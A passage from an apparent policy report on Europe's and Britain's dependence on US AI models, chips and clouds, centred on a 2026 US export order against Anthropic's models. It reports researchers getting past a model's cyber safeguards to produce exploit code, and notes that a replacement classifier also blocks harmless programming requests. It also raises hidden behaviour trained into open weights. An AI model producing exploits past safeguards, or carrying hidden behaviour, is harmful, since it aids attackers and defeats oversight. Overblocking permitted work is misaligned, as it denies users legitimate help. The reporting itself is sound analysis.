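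The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the policy since then as non-enforcement. For an allied public buyer, the shortage is now a bigger obstacle than the law, but the US government could change that without asking the buyer's government.

To secure chips for the gigafactories, the European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, following up on the EU's trade deal with the US. It wants the winning consortia to have "seamless access" to the hardware they need. The consortia may buy from suppliers in Europe or "likeminded countries", and may set aside part of the order for European start-ups. A letter of intent usually creates no enforceable duty to deliver, and the companies cannot promise that their government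 will always let them export. The letters might therefore help Europe get chips sooner, but they offer little protection against an embargo.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders, could use it.

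Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

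Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working.

Anthropic disputed the reason for the order as well as its scope. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, and says all of them could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order took little away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity leaders also signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

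#### Treating access as an export

The order was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company that it needs a licence without first publishing a general rule. In SC Media UK, the lawyer Fiona Phillips contrasts this with chip controls, which generally set out restrictions in advance. But chip controls can also be sudden, as when the government told Nvidia in August 2022 and again in April 2025 that some of its sales to China now needed licences.

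Treating remote use of a model as an export was more unusual. Mayer Brown points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software on someone else's server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought BIS did not yet have it. One of the letter's two legal grounds concerned military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet the licence requirement covered every foreign person worldwide.

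Legion, a legal technology start-up with developers in Canada, went to court on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. If BIS has this authority, it could use the same reasoning against other cloud services, including those that foreign governments rent.

#### Responses from allies

European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission took the US export controls on Anthropic as further evidence that Europe needed more technological sovereignty. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) reports that politicians who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the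 Netherlands, did the same. The Decoder reported that European experts disagreed about what to do next and that the continent was short of large data centres, electricity and competitive AI companies.

Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. At the G7 summit, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of the risk of depending on one provider for critical infrastructure.

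#### The terms of return

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain "trusted partners", all American organisations, from the Mythos 5 restrictions. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over when Glasswing's international partners could have Mythos 5.

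Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and that some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse. The product on sale in July therefore had different safeguards from the one evaluators had tested before its release.

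Anthropic also promised to give designated US agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and warn officials quickly about serious ways to bypass the safeguards. It also promised "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. The government therefore gained better conditions for testing without buying accelerators, but it will test Anthropic's models on computing power that Anthropic supplies. The published commitments included nothing comparable for foreign evaluators.

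### Whether foreign evaluators lost access

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the restrictions on foreign access also applied to AI safety institutes outside the US. The clearest case is ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which was invited to join Glasswing and then learned that it would get no access, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, kept access to an older version, Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not explain how it had decided who could keep access.

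ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

It is less clear whether AISI lost access. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had tested both models before their release and that they were now unavailable worldwide, but she did not say whether AISI still had them. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI could test Mythos 5 while it was otherwise limited to selected American organisations. AISI certainly had the model by 25 July, when the incident in its cyber tests began, so any interruption lasted six weeks at most, and probably less.

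In the same debate, a peer said that AISI had found ways round the models' safeguards before launch and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister's reply did not address this. If the peer was right, Britain's evaluators found weaknesses but could not delay the release, whereas the Commerce Department took the models off the market with one letter.

AISI then missed early access to a newer model, although no export order required this. Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1 before the release on 1 September, although comparable American organisations had access, according to a Financial Times report described in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This was the first time a developer had denied AISI pre-launch access to a major model. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects more of this, because Washington increasingly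 treats its lead in AI as a security asset. But OpenAI gave AISI early access to GPT-6 Astra in the same period, and AISI regained its access after the 17-day pause that the White House requested that month.

### What domestic machines could have kept running

Europe's public supercomputers worked normally throughout June, but they could not have restored Fable 5 because Anthropic held the weights. Anthropic switched the model off on its own services and on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so a customer using it through a data centre in Frankfurt lost access along with everyone else. More public machines would have helped only if they held the weights, and an American developer might need an export licence to install the weights on those machines.

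Downloaded open-weight models would have kept running because, as AISI notes, their providers cannot change or withdraw them once they are in use. A hospital or regulator with its own copy could have carried on that Friday evening, but only on a machine that nobody else could switch off. Many machines in Britain do not meet that condition. Foreign cloud providers own and operate most of the computing infrastructure on British soil, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*.

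Such a fallback would also be useful for evaluation. AISI relied on an Anthropic model to run its sabotage tests in late 2025. The June order did not affect that model, but a broader order could have cut off AISI's access to both the model that ran the tests and the models it wanted to test. An open-weight model on Isambard-AI could run the tests without that risk, though perhaps less well.

The June outage was also narrow, since most foreign users could switch to Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and lose only a few months of progress. Open weights would matter far more if Washington restricted every leading American model at once. That became more plausible later in June, when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

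### The gap between open and closed models

How much a country would lose by falling back on open-weight models depends on how far they trail closed ones. Several groups have measured this gap by comparing an open-weight model's release date with that of the closed model it matches.

| Measurement in 2026 | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
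| AISI, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, cyber (October) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI, general ability (January to May) | average of the best | 4 |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |

The October figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is the newest. Together with AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months, it suggests that the gap on cyber tasks had stopped shrinking by autumn, though the two groups use different tests. For general ability, Epoch AI compares the average gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The last row is an inference from CAISI's (2026) finding that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

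These measurements can miss sudden jumps at the frontier. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Those two models brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had ever seen, and AISI does not claim that open-weight models will catch up with them as quickly as they did with earlier ones. According to UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at the simulated company attack, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven.

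A lag of half a year hardly matters to an office that summarises letters, but it could leave a bank exposed to attackers who have the newest model. Open-weight models are cheaper to run, however. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a government that relies on them exchanges one foreign supplier for another. The new supplier has less power over copies already downloaded, but it can stop releasing new models. It could also have trained hidden behaviour into the weights, and evaluators do not yet have reliable ways to detect it.

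### Domestic chips

The European Processor Initiative was the EU's main attempt to design its own supercomputer chips. It ran from December 2018 to March 2026 with a budget of €150 million, less than a third of the budget for the JUPITER supercomputer. About 30 companies, universities and research centres took part.

Its main product is Rhea1, a processor from SiPearl, a French company that the project created in 2019. Rhea1 has 80 Arm cores and 61 billion transistors. In 2026 SiPearl showed it running standard Linux and two common supercomputing benchmarks on a test board. JUPITER's designers had chosen Rhea1 for part of the machine, but it opened in 2025 with Nvidia superchips and no Rhea1 processors. A successor, Rhea2, is due to go into Alice Recoque, Europe's next very large supercomputer.

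Rhea1 is a general-purpose processor, so it does not replace the accelerators that run AI models. The project's work on accelerators got as far as a working test chip based on RISC-V, a chip standard that anyone can use without a licence. A follow-up project, DARE, is continuing that work. The project gave Europe trained engineers, a chip company and reusable designs, but no accelerator that a gigafactory could order. Europe also still depends on TSMC, which makes Rhea1 in Taiwan.

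Britain is spending £1.1 billion on a hardware plan, including up to £400 million to buy new types of AI chip. The minister told the Lords that Britain did not need to control everything and should aim to make things "that no one else can do without". But Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, warns in Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* that scientific strengths "may not be sufficient" to secure access.

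Even if these efforts had already succeeded, a British or European accelerator would not have restored Fable 5. It would help in a chip embargo some years from now, provided a manufacturer in a friendly country was still willing to make it.

A domestic model would give Britain more protection against an order like June's. Lionel Tarassenko, a peer who advises the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that the institute could lead a team to train one for millions of pounds. That price is plausible, since renting the computing time used for Switzerland's Apertus would cost roughly $15 million. For that money, Britain would probably get a similar model, less capable than GLM-5.2 but one it could trust more.

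### Several suppliers

Buying chips from several companies is the cheapest protection against a shortage, a bankruptcy or a price rise. Britain already does this, with Nvidia chips in Bristol and both Intel and AMD chips in Cambridge. Using several suppliers takes extra work, because programs written for Nvidia's software need changes before they run well on other chips.

Having several suppliers protects a buyer against a government order only if the suppliers are in different countries. Nvidia, Intel, AMD and Qualcomm are all American, and so are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A European buyer with contracts from all of them would still depend on the US government's decisions. For models, the practical backup is an open-weight model, which a state can download before it is needed at almost no cost. The state would also have to reserve enough accelerators to run the model and test in advance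 that its essential services could switch to it.

### Agreements with allies

Researchers at the University of Surrey advise countries to negotiate intergovernmental guarantees of access rather than rely on commercial contracts. The June order supports this advice, because Anthropic had to obey its own government regardless of its contracts with foreign customers. G7 leaders also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. Chatham House warns that the scheme would increase other countries' fears of being left behind.

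The 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes to share access to models did not get Britain an exemption. AISI has since announced closer cooperation with Germany and with Australia's AI safety institute. These partners can share methods and findings, but none can order an American developer to keep a model available. Allies would have more influence if they bargained together, since the Netherlands has ASML and South Korea has two of the three main memory makers. They would be reluctant to use that influence, because their companies would lose sales and their data centres need the finished chips.

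A promise limited to evaluators would be easier to get than one covering all users. AISI and ENISA need access for only a few vetted staff, so exempting them would add little to the risk that worried Washington. The Commerce Department has already shown that this is practical by exempting a list of named organisations and their foreign employees in its letter of 26 June. That list could have included an allied testing institute.

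## Whether public spending weakens the large cloud companies

Governments are paying for supercomputers, gigafactories and European clouds partly to rely less on Amazon, Microsoft and Google. New machines reduce that reliance only if customers use them instead of the American companies' services. So far few customers have switched, and a shortage of European machines is only part of the reason.

### Who sells cloud services in Europe

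European cloud providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, according to the European Commission. The market research firm Synergy Research Group reports the same figures in *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025), and found that the share was still about 15% in 2024.

The European companies' sales more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the whole market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 70% of it. SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the largest European providers, had 2% each. The Synergy analyst John Dinsdale says in TelecomTV's *Europe’s cloud players are minnows on their home turf* that no European company comes close to challenging the Americans for the lead.

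Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $107 billion a year earlier. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google's share rose by three percentage points over that year and Amazon's fell by three. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* had put Amazon at 29%, Microsoft at 20% and Google at 13% in 2025, so Amazon now has about 26% and Google about 16%. Amazon is losing share, but Google, the company most clearly gaining it, is also American.

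Anthropic also entered the worldwide top ten for the first time, presumably because it sells so much access to its models. An evaluator who wants to rent machines from a company with no stake in frontier AI therefore has one more large provider to avoid.

### How a cloud company keeps its customers

Suppose a city council runs its tax and housing systems on Amazon's cloud. It can copy its files to another provider fairly easily. Its programs are harder to move, because they use Amazon's own database, login and monitoring services, and a competitor's versions work differently. Programmers would have to rewrite and retest the code while the old system kept running. The European Commission concludes in a press release of 8 December 2026, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, that such proprietary features make it difficult for businesses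 to leave either company.

The Commission also estimates that a medium-sized municipality would pay between €4.7 million and €6 million over five years to transfer about 30% of its systems to a sovereign cloud, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. A ministry would pay between €16.6 million and €18.6 million. A European provider has to be much cheaper than the municipality's current one, or safer in a way the municipality values, to make up for the cost of moving.

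Cloud companies usually let customers bring data in for free but charge them to take it out. Since 2024 the three largest have waived this fee for customers who leave completely. Everyday transfers between two clouds can still cost money, which discourages a customer from keeping a second supplier ready.

Start-ups often choose a hyperscaler because it gives them free credits. Their engineers then learn its tools and build the product around them. In *Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe*, a study for Germany's Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, Saari and Wu (2026) list the credits and the acquired skills among the reasons customers stay.

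More recently, closed models have given the large cloud companies another advantage. An organisation that already has a contract with Amazon can add Anthropic's models to it without vetting another supplier. For years, Microsoft was the only large cloud company that could sell OpenAI's main commercial models. European clouds cannot offer these models without the developers' permission.

### The case that AI spending strengthens the hyperscalers

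Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud*, argue that European AI policy may increase the dependence on US cloud companies that it is meant to reduce. Both work with the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the concentration of power in the technology industry. They consider three things a government might pay for.

1. It can encourage businesses and public bodies to use AI. Most of them want closed models, which the developers sell through Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Wider use of AI therefore brings those clouds more revenue, some of which pays for the next generation of models.
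2. It can pay for machines to train European models. Training happens once, but a successful model has to answer requests every day, quickly and in many countries. Hyperscalers have the servers and the customers for this, so the developer hands the finished model over to them.
3. It can pay for machines to run models. These have to be busy nearly all the time to cover their cost, and European demand is small and scattered. The only customers large enough to fill them are leading American AI companies, so the public ends up subsidising those companies.

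Saari and Wu call the neglect of what happens after training "handover blindness". A government that counts only the training run will think it has a European model, even though the model's users depend on an American cloud.

#### DeepL and SAP

Kaltheuner and Saari's main example is DeepL, a translation company in Cologne. DeepL trains its own models in Sweden and used to promise paying customers that it would process their data only on its own servers, in Germany and Iceland. In April 2026 it told them that it was partnering with Amazon and would no longer limit processing to its own servers.

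DeepL was moving into live voice translation, where even a short delay spoils the conversation. Kaltheuner and Saari think the company could not have served the whole world from Sweden, and building data centres elsewhere would have meant taking on debt shortly before a planned stock market listing. Amazon also has an online marketplace where large companies can buy DeepL through their existing accounts. By Kaltheuner and Saari's account, no European provider could have offered the same combination.

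The DeepL example is good evidence that companies turn to hyperscalers for worldwide distribution, but weaker evidence about public machines, because DeepL trained its models in its own data centre.

Their other example is OpenAI for Germany, a service that SAP markets as sovereign and that they say runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. This shows that the service depends on Microsoft's technology, but not necessarily on Microsoft as its operator. Microsoft does not operate Bleu in France, for example, which also uses its technology.

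#### The data centre at Lacchiarella

The claim about who would fill public capacity rests mainly on a case in Italy. On 12 May 2025 the European Investment Fund and Italy's national development bank announced a €200 million investment in a data centre fund managed by the investment company PIMCO. Two days later Apto, which builds data centres for the fund, announced a €3.4 billion campus at Lacchiarella, near Milan.

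Apto did not name the future tenant. Saari and Wu think it will probably be an American hyperscaler, because lenders to such a large project usually want a tenant signed up in advance, and Saari and Wu know of no European company that is big enough. Apto also advertises data centres built to hyperscalers' specifications. But they could not confirm that the tenant will be a hyperscaler, and they accept that the fund might be building for several smaller tenants. Kaltheuner and Saari later cite the case as an example of a large AI company becoming the main customer, which is more than the study established.

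The €200 million was also an ordinary investment in a fund, with no published conditions on who could use the buildings, whereas public bodies decide who gets computing time on EuroHPC's machines. The Italian case is a good reason to attach conditions to public money, but it does not show that a machine with such conditions would serve American companies.

The argument about closed models is the most convincing of the three, because adding European machines does not make closed models available on them. The handover argument is weaker for open models. Anyone can run Switzerland's Apertus, so a hospital can use it on a local server even if most other users choose Amazon. Outsiders can also keep testing an open model wherever it runs, so a handover threatens independence from suppliers more than it threatens scrutiny.

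### Smaller AI clouds

One reply is that Europe already has other AI clouds, which public money could help grow. Saari and Wu studied 19 that operate in the EU or plan to, using data from November 2025. Thirteen are neoclouds and six are older cloud companies that have added accelerators. Not all are European, since CoreWeave, Crusoe and Vast.ai are American.

Some rivals of the large cloud companies compete well on price. An eight-chip Nvidia H100 server cost an average of $98 an hour from a hyperscaler and $34 from a neocloud, according to Uptime Institute figures that Saari and Wu cite. The neoclouds keep prices down by employing fewer people and selling little except computing power.

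They also take much more risk. Saari and Wu give the example of a $40,000 accelerator that becomes obsolete in two years. If it rents for $2.50 an hour, the price Hugging Face assumes, the owner has to rent it out for 16,000 hours, or 91% of those two years, just to recover the purchase price. If the chip stays useful for four years, 46% is enough. Many providers say older chips remain useful for less demanding work, but Nvidia brings out a new generation every 12 to 18 months, which lowers what customers will pay for the previous one.

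A neocloud therefore wants customers who will commit to years of heavy use, and these are mostly hyperscalers and large AI companies. As a result, the largest neoclouds often supply the companies they are supposed to replace. Microsoft and OpenAI accounted for between 62% and 77% of CoreWeave's revenue. Without Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, the combined revenue of CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda would have been only about $1 billion.

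Smaller European cloud providers mostly sell to hospitals, defence firms and other customers with strict data rules. Many providers are competing for that business, and the public AI factories and gigafactories will offer computing power to some of the same customers, often free or subsidised. Public spending could therefore hurt private European cloud providers as well as help them.

Hyperscalers also have lower costs in some areas. Saari and Wu estimate that hyperscalers pay about 25% less for European data centre space than other wholesale customers and about 50% less than retail customers. About 78% of the 19 providers have a partnership with Nvidia, so customers who move to them often replace dependence on a cloud company with closer dependence on a chip company.

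Saari and Wu propose a common platform that would pool demand from many European users and supply from many providers. A provider could then invest based on demand from several hundred small customers instead of one large American company. Nvidia already runs a private platform of this kind, and Saari and Wu fear it will turn the providers into interchangeable suppliers with thin profits. A public platform could cause the same problem if it compared providers only on price.

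### Public bodies as guaranteed customers

Governments could supply the steady demand themselves. The Commission wants European providers to have 30% of the European market by 2035. Its forecasts, presumably for a Europe without the new law, are 17% in the optimistic case, 15% in the middle one and 10% in the pessimistic one. CADA's procurement rules are supposed to make up much of the difference.

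The guaranteed part of this demand would probably be small, judging by the Commission's figures. Agence Europe reports that the Commission, after discussions with three public authorities, estimated that 70% of public uses would need only CADA's level 1 and 20% would need level 2. Only the remaining 10% would need level 3 or 4, which largely exclude American-owned providers.

Suppose public bodies bought a third of all cloud services in Europe and spent the same amount on each use. Moving a tenth of that spending to European providers would raise their market share from 15% to about 18%. To reach 30%, European companies would also have to win many contracts that remained open to American bidders, or persuade private businesses to switch.

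The Commission also wants public bodies to buy together. It assumes joint purchasing would start at 2% of national spending on cloud and AI services and reach 20% after ten years. Joint contracts could give a European provider enough certainty to buy accelerators. But they could be too large for most European providers to fulfil, although the Commission says it wants to create opportunities for smaller ones.

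Another risk of guaranteed demand is that public bodies will use AI they do not need. Saari and Wu warn that governments might adopt AI to support local suppliers rather than to improve a service.

### Open-weight models and reserved capacity

Open-weight models are the best answer to closed ones, because a European cloud needs no developer's permission to host them. Kaltheuner and Saari reply that few European clouds host open-weight models at the frontier. In June 2026, the largest model at IONOS, a German provider, was Llama 3.1 405B, which had been a leading model two years earlier. Scaleway, a French provider, was further ahead, with a model that had been near the frontier in late 2025. A provider will not set aside dozens of accelerators for a new model until it has customers, but it cannot attract them without offering the model.

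A large public body could break this deadlock by committing to use one. At $2.50 per accelerator-hour, the 64 accelerators recommended for Kimi K3 would cost about $1.4 million a year. A ministry could afford that, and an evaluator could use the same installation when the ministry didn't need it. But public bodies are only part of the market, and businesses that want the most capable closed models would still buy them from the large cloud companies.

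Stanford HAI also recommends open-source AI as a way to gain more choice without losing access to advanced models. It found that most smaller companies selling "sovereign" AI build on foreign technology, so their customers get more suppliers to choose from but not full independence.

Rules on who may use public machines could address the fear of subsidising American companies. In the European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (March 2026), an association of AI entrepreneurs asked the EU to reject gigafactory consortia dominated by non-European hyperscalers and to reserve publicly funded capacity for European users, giving priority to start-ups, small firms and researchers. Other users would need prior approval. EU law already allows EuroHPC to restrict or exclude foreign participants when they threaten the Union's strategic interests or security.

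These rules are reasonable, even though the forum's members would benefit from them. Their main limit is that governments and the EU will pay for only part of each gigafactory. The private consortium could still rent the rest to an American AI company, and might need to do so to repay its investors. Reserved accelerators could also stand idle if European demand stayed low, so governments would need to decide how long to hold them before offering them to anyone else.

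### Switching rights and competition law

The EU can also make hyperscalers easier to leave without buying chips. Its Data Act has given cloud customers a right to switch providers since September 2025. A contract can require at most two months' notice, after which the provider normally has 30 days to complete the move. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching, and may charge only their actual costs for transferring data between clouds that a customer uses side by side.

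These rights help the city council with the easier part of its move. For basic computing and storage, the old provider must help the council get an equivalent service elsewhere. For more specialised services, the provider must offer open interfaces and hand over the data in a usable format, but the council still has to rewrite programs that use Amazon's own tools.

The Digital Markets Act regulates the power of "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. The Commission usually identifies them by size, using criteria that include at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Cloud companies had not been named under these criteria because they sell mainly to organisations, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission therefore investigated their market position instead, and on 8 December 2026 it named Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as gatekeepers.

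The two companies have six months to comply and risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, identifies two useful duties. A gatekeeper may not restrict users from switching between the software and services they reach through its platform, which could help separate bundled products. It must also let users transfer their data continuously and in real time, so a customer could keep an up-to-date copy with a second provider.

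Kirkwood adds that few of the law's other rules were written with clouds in mind. The Commission is still investigating whether the law suits the cloud market. Foo (2026) reports in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules* that Amazon will challenge its designation in court and that Microsoft complains regulators ignored Google's growing power.

Microsoft has an obvious interest in making this complaint, but the weakness is real. A customer who finds it easier to leave Amazon may go to Google, which is growing fast and does not have the same duties. Neither law requires an AI developer to let a European cloud host its closed models. The Commission itself says the Data Act makes switching possible but does not create more competitive European services to switch to.

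As a first step, switching rights still look like better value than new machines. They help every customer in the EU, including those who only want to bargain for a lower price, and they cost taxpayers little. A new European cloud also needs them, because it cannot win customers who are unable to leave their current supplier.

### The record of Gaia-X

Germany and France launched Gaia-X in 2019 to strengthen Europe's control over its data. It wrote common rules rather than trying to build a new cloud company. The rules were meant to let customers combine services from different providers and check how each one handled data, security and switching. Companies that followed the rules could earn labels, and the highest label requires a head office in the EU.

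Progress was slow, partly because of disputes among the corporate members. Scaleway, one of the 22 founding members, announced in November 2021 that it was leaving. The first 176 services that met the rules appeared a year later. By November 2025 a catalogue listed more than 600 services from 15 providers, but only five providers had services with the highest label.

European providers, however, lost market share in the early years. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers Double in Size but Lose Market Share* (2021) put their share at well under 16%, and its *European Cloud Providers Continue to Grow but Still Lose Market Share* (2022) put it at 13%. Synergy later gave 15% for 2022, so it must have revised its data or method, and small differences between its reports mean little. Its latest series shows a fall until 2022 and almost no change since.

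Gaia-X therefore did not reverse the decline. It might have helped to stop it, but so might rising concern about American law or the growth of particular European companies. The project is a fair test of labels and technical standards that no customer has to use. It is weaker evidence about public spending, because it did not promise providers any sales. CADA's procurement rules are meant to add such a promise.

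In 2012 the French state took a one-third stake in each of two new cloud companies, Cloudwatt and Numergy. Neither won enough customers, and their telecoms shareholders had absorbed both by early 2016. Dividing the money between two competitors probably did not help, and Europe could repeat that mistake with its gigafactories and national AI clouds.

### How to tell whether dependence is falling

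A rise in European providers' market share would be the simplest sign that public spending is weakening the large cloud companies, but market share could mislead on its own. If a French company sells a service built on Google's software, its revenue may count as European even though it still needs Google's updates. The share could also stay at 15% while customers became less dependent on the large companies because more of them had a tested way to leave.

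| Measure | Position in 2026 | Evidence of falling dependence |
|---|---|---|
| European providers' share of revenue | About 15%, flat since 2022 | A rise lasting several years, including in AI services and without American software |
| Ease of leaving | The Commission finds switching difficult | Public bodies regularly move systems, or rehearse moving them |
| Open-weight models on European clouds | Mostly older or compressed versions in June | New models available within weeks of release |
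| Models trained on public machines | No regular figures on where they run | Most users reach them through providers that no hyperscaler controls |
| Users of the gigafactories | None open yet | European customers fill them without a large American tenant |

Governments could collect most of this information by making its disclosure a condition of public funding. A developer that trains a model on a EuroHPC machine could report each year where it runs the model, and a gigafactory could publish how much of its capacity its largest customers use.

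Outages also show how much customers depend on the large cloud companies. From 12 to 14 November 2026, a worldwide Microsoft outage disrupted government services, healthcare, schools and policing. Auditors could ask each affected public body whether it had a backup, how long the backup took to start and whether the backup also relied on Microsoft. They could ask the same questions after the next large outage to see whether more services had kept running.

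## What public computing costs, owned or rented

A state that buys a supercomputer pays most of the bill before anyone uses it, and an idle accelerator costs almost as much as a busy one. The cost of each hour of use therefore depends as much on how heavily people use the machine as on its purchase price.

### The cost of an accelerator-hour

The calculation divides everything the owner spends by the hours people actually use:

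Cost per hour = (P + R) ÷ (N × Y × 8,760 × U)

P is the purchase price, including housing for the machine, and R is the owner's running costs over the machine's life, such as electricity and staff. N is the number of accelerators, Y is the years of service, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and U is the share of those hours that the accelerators are in use.

Isambard-AI has 5,448 accelerators and funding for five years of operation. It could supply 239 million accelerator-hours in that time if it never stopped, or 191 million at 80% use. Its price is usually given as £225 million. HPE's *UK Government invests £225m to create UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* (2023) describes that sum as an award to the University of Bristol out of a £300 million government investment. Dividing £225 million by 191 million hours gives £1.18 per accelerator-hour. At 40% use, the cost doubles to £2.36.

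The £225 million paid for much more than chips. According to the University of Bristol's contract notice, *Isambard AI* (2023), HPE's contract was worth £175.9 million before VAT, or about £211 million with VAT at 20%. The contract includes the network, storage, software, the prefabricated units that house the machine, five years of support and eventual decommissioning. The university gave suppliers two weeks to bid and only HPE bid, so competition probably did little to lower the price.

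That leaves about £14 million of the award, which could hardly pay for five years of electricity and staff. At full load, the 5-megawatt site would use 219 million kilowatt-hours over five years, so £14 million would allow about 6p per kilowatt-hour, with nothing left for wages. TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer* reports a further £75 million for running costs over five years. *Status of UK AI Supercomputing* (Alam, 2025), a talk from the centre that runs the machine, also puts the total at more than £300 million. At £300 million, an hour costs £1.57 at 80% use and £3.14 at 40%.

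The grant terms in the University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description* allow a sixth year. If running costs stayed at £15 million a year, each hour in that year would cost 39p, because the state would already have paid for the hardware. The average over all six years would fall to about £1.38.

### Comparing the cost with rent

Rental prices vary widely. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that 75 providers post online. In November 2026, the median for chips released between 2020 and 2023, which include Nvidia's H100, was $1.60 an hour. Amazon charges $5.97 per H100-hour for capacity that customers reserve and pay for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). Raconteur reports that contract prices rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in 2026.

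At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, Isambard-AI costs about $2.04 an hour at 80% use and $1.63 at 100% use. Dividing $1.63 by an hourly rental price gives the share of time the machine must be in use before it becomes cheaper than renting.

| Rental price per accelerator-hour | Use needed for Isambard-AI to be cheaper |
|---|---|
| $1.60, median posted price for 2020–23 chips | More than 100%, so never |
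| $2.35, contract price in 2026 | 70% |
| $5.97, Amazon's prepaid H100s | 27% |

These comparisons are rough because the products differ. The $1.60 median includes weaker chips such as the L40S as well as the H100. Isambard-AI's H100-class superchips have extra memory, and a fast network lets thousands of them work on one model. The cheapest rented servers may offer neither, and some providers charge separately for storage.

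Taxes and financing also distort the comparison. The British figure appears to include VAT, while cloud companies usually post prices without it. Removing VAT would make Isambard-AI look cheaper. Including the cost of borrowing would make it look more expensive, since a loan of £225 million at 4%, repaid over five years, would add about 12% to the purchase price. A cloud company's rent has to cover its own financing costs and a profit.

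Renting and owning also carry different risks. Someone who rents on demand stops paying when the test ends, while an owner keeps paying for idle chips. But an owner is protected when rents rise, as they did in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes a 40% increase in H100 rents to a surge in demand for Anthropic's models and open-weight ones, and to AI companies spending newly raised money on chips.

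### How busy public machines are

Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, and every call for applications was oversubscribed, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. These figures are good evidence of demand, but they do not measure how many hours the accelerators were in use. A team can be awarded hours and not use them all. Accelerators also sit idle during repairs, or while the system waits for enough free nodes to start a large job.

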